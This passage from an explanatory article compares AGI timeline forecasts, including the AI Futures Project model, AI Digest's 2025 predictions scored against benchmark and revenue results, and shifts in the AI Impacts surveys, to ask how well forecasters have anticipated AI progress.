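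In the Cybernews survey, 66% also said that AGI already exists or will within five years. Since this and the 52% add up to 118%, at least 18% of the researchers must hold both views. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon. They would probably be the ones to predict a jump, but neither survey included that question.

The AI Futures Project has studied most closely how long the last stretch would take, and its August update gave a very fast one a lower probability. In its earlier model, AI benefited from a better algorithm immediately. In reality, a developer has to train a new model first. Halstead also suspects that research has other unavoidable delays, so in a quarter of his simulations he sets a minimum of six months between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland adjusts toward a shorter stretch, because AI could speed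 up chip design and production.

### How past forecasts have done

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but AI Digest's survey included predictions for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI has compared them with what happened:

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
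| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters probably expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else, yet they predicted only about half the actual revenue. They were wrong partly because they started from an outdated figure instead of the correct one, about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only about $19 billion.

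On some questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts have underestimated how fast AI would progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would be about 6% a year, and less than 10% by the end of 2026. AI did this in 2026, whatever the Clay Institute decides about the prize. In spring 2026, the experts also predicted that METR's 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

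Some people with short timelines have erred in the other direction, expecting progress too soon. TechBullion notes that Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026. The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and finds that actual progress is running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It also expected the Chinese government to consolidate the country's AI companies by mid-2026, and sees no sign that this has happened.

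The date by which researchers see an even chance of machines that can do every task has moved earlier in each new AI Impacts survey, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. If researchers had been taking all the evidence into account, they should have been about as likely to move the date later as earlier. Three moves in the same direction suggest that they have tended to underestimate progress, though the people surveyed changed each time and most of the shift came between 2022 and 2023.

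We can't tell whose AGI date to believe from how accurate their short-term forecasts have been. In AI Digest's survey, the short-term forecasts of people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those of people who expected them later. Forecasters can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how closely the tests relate to general intelligence.
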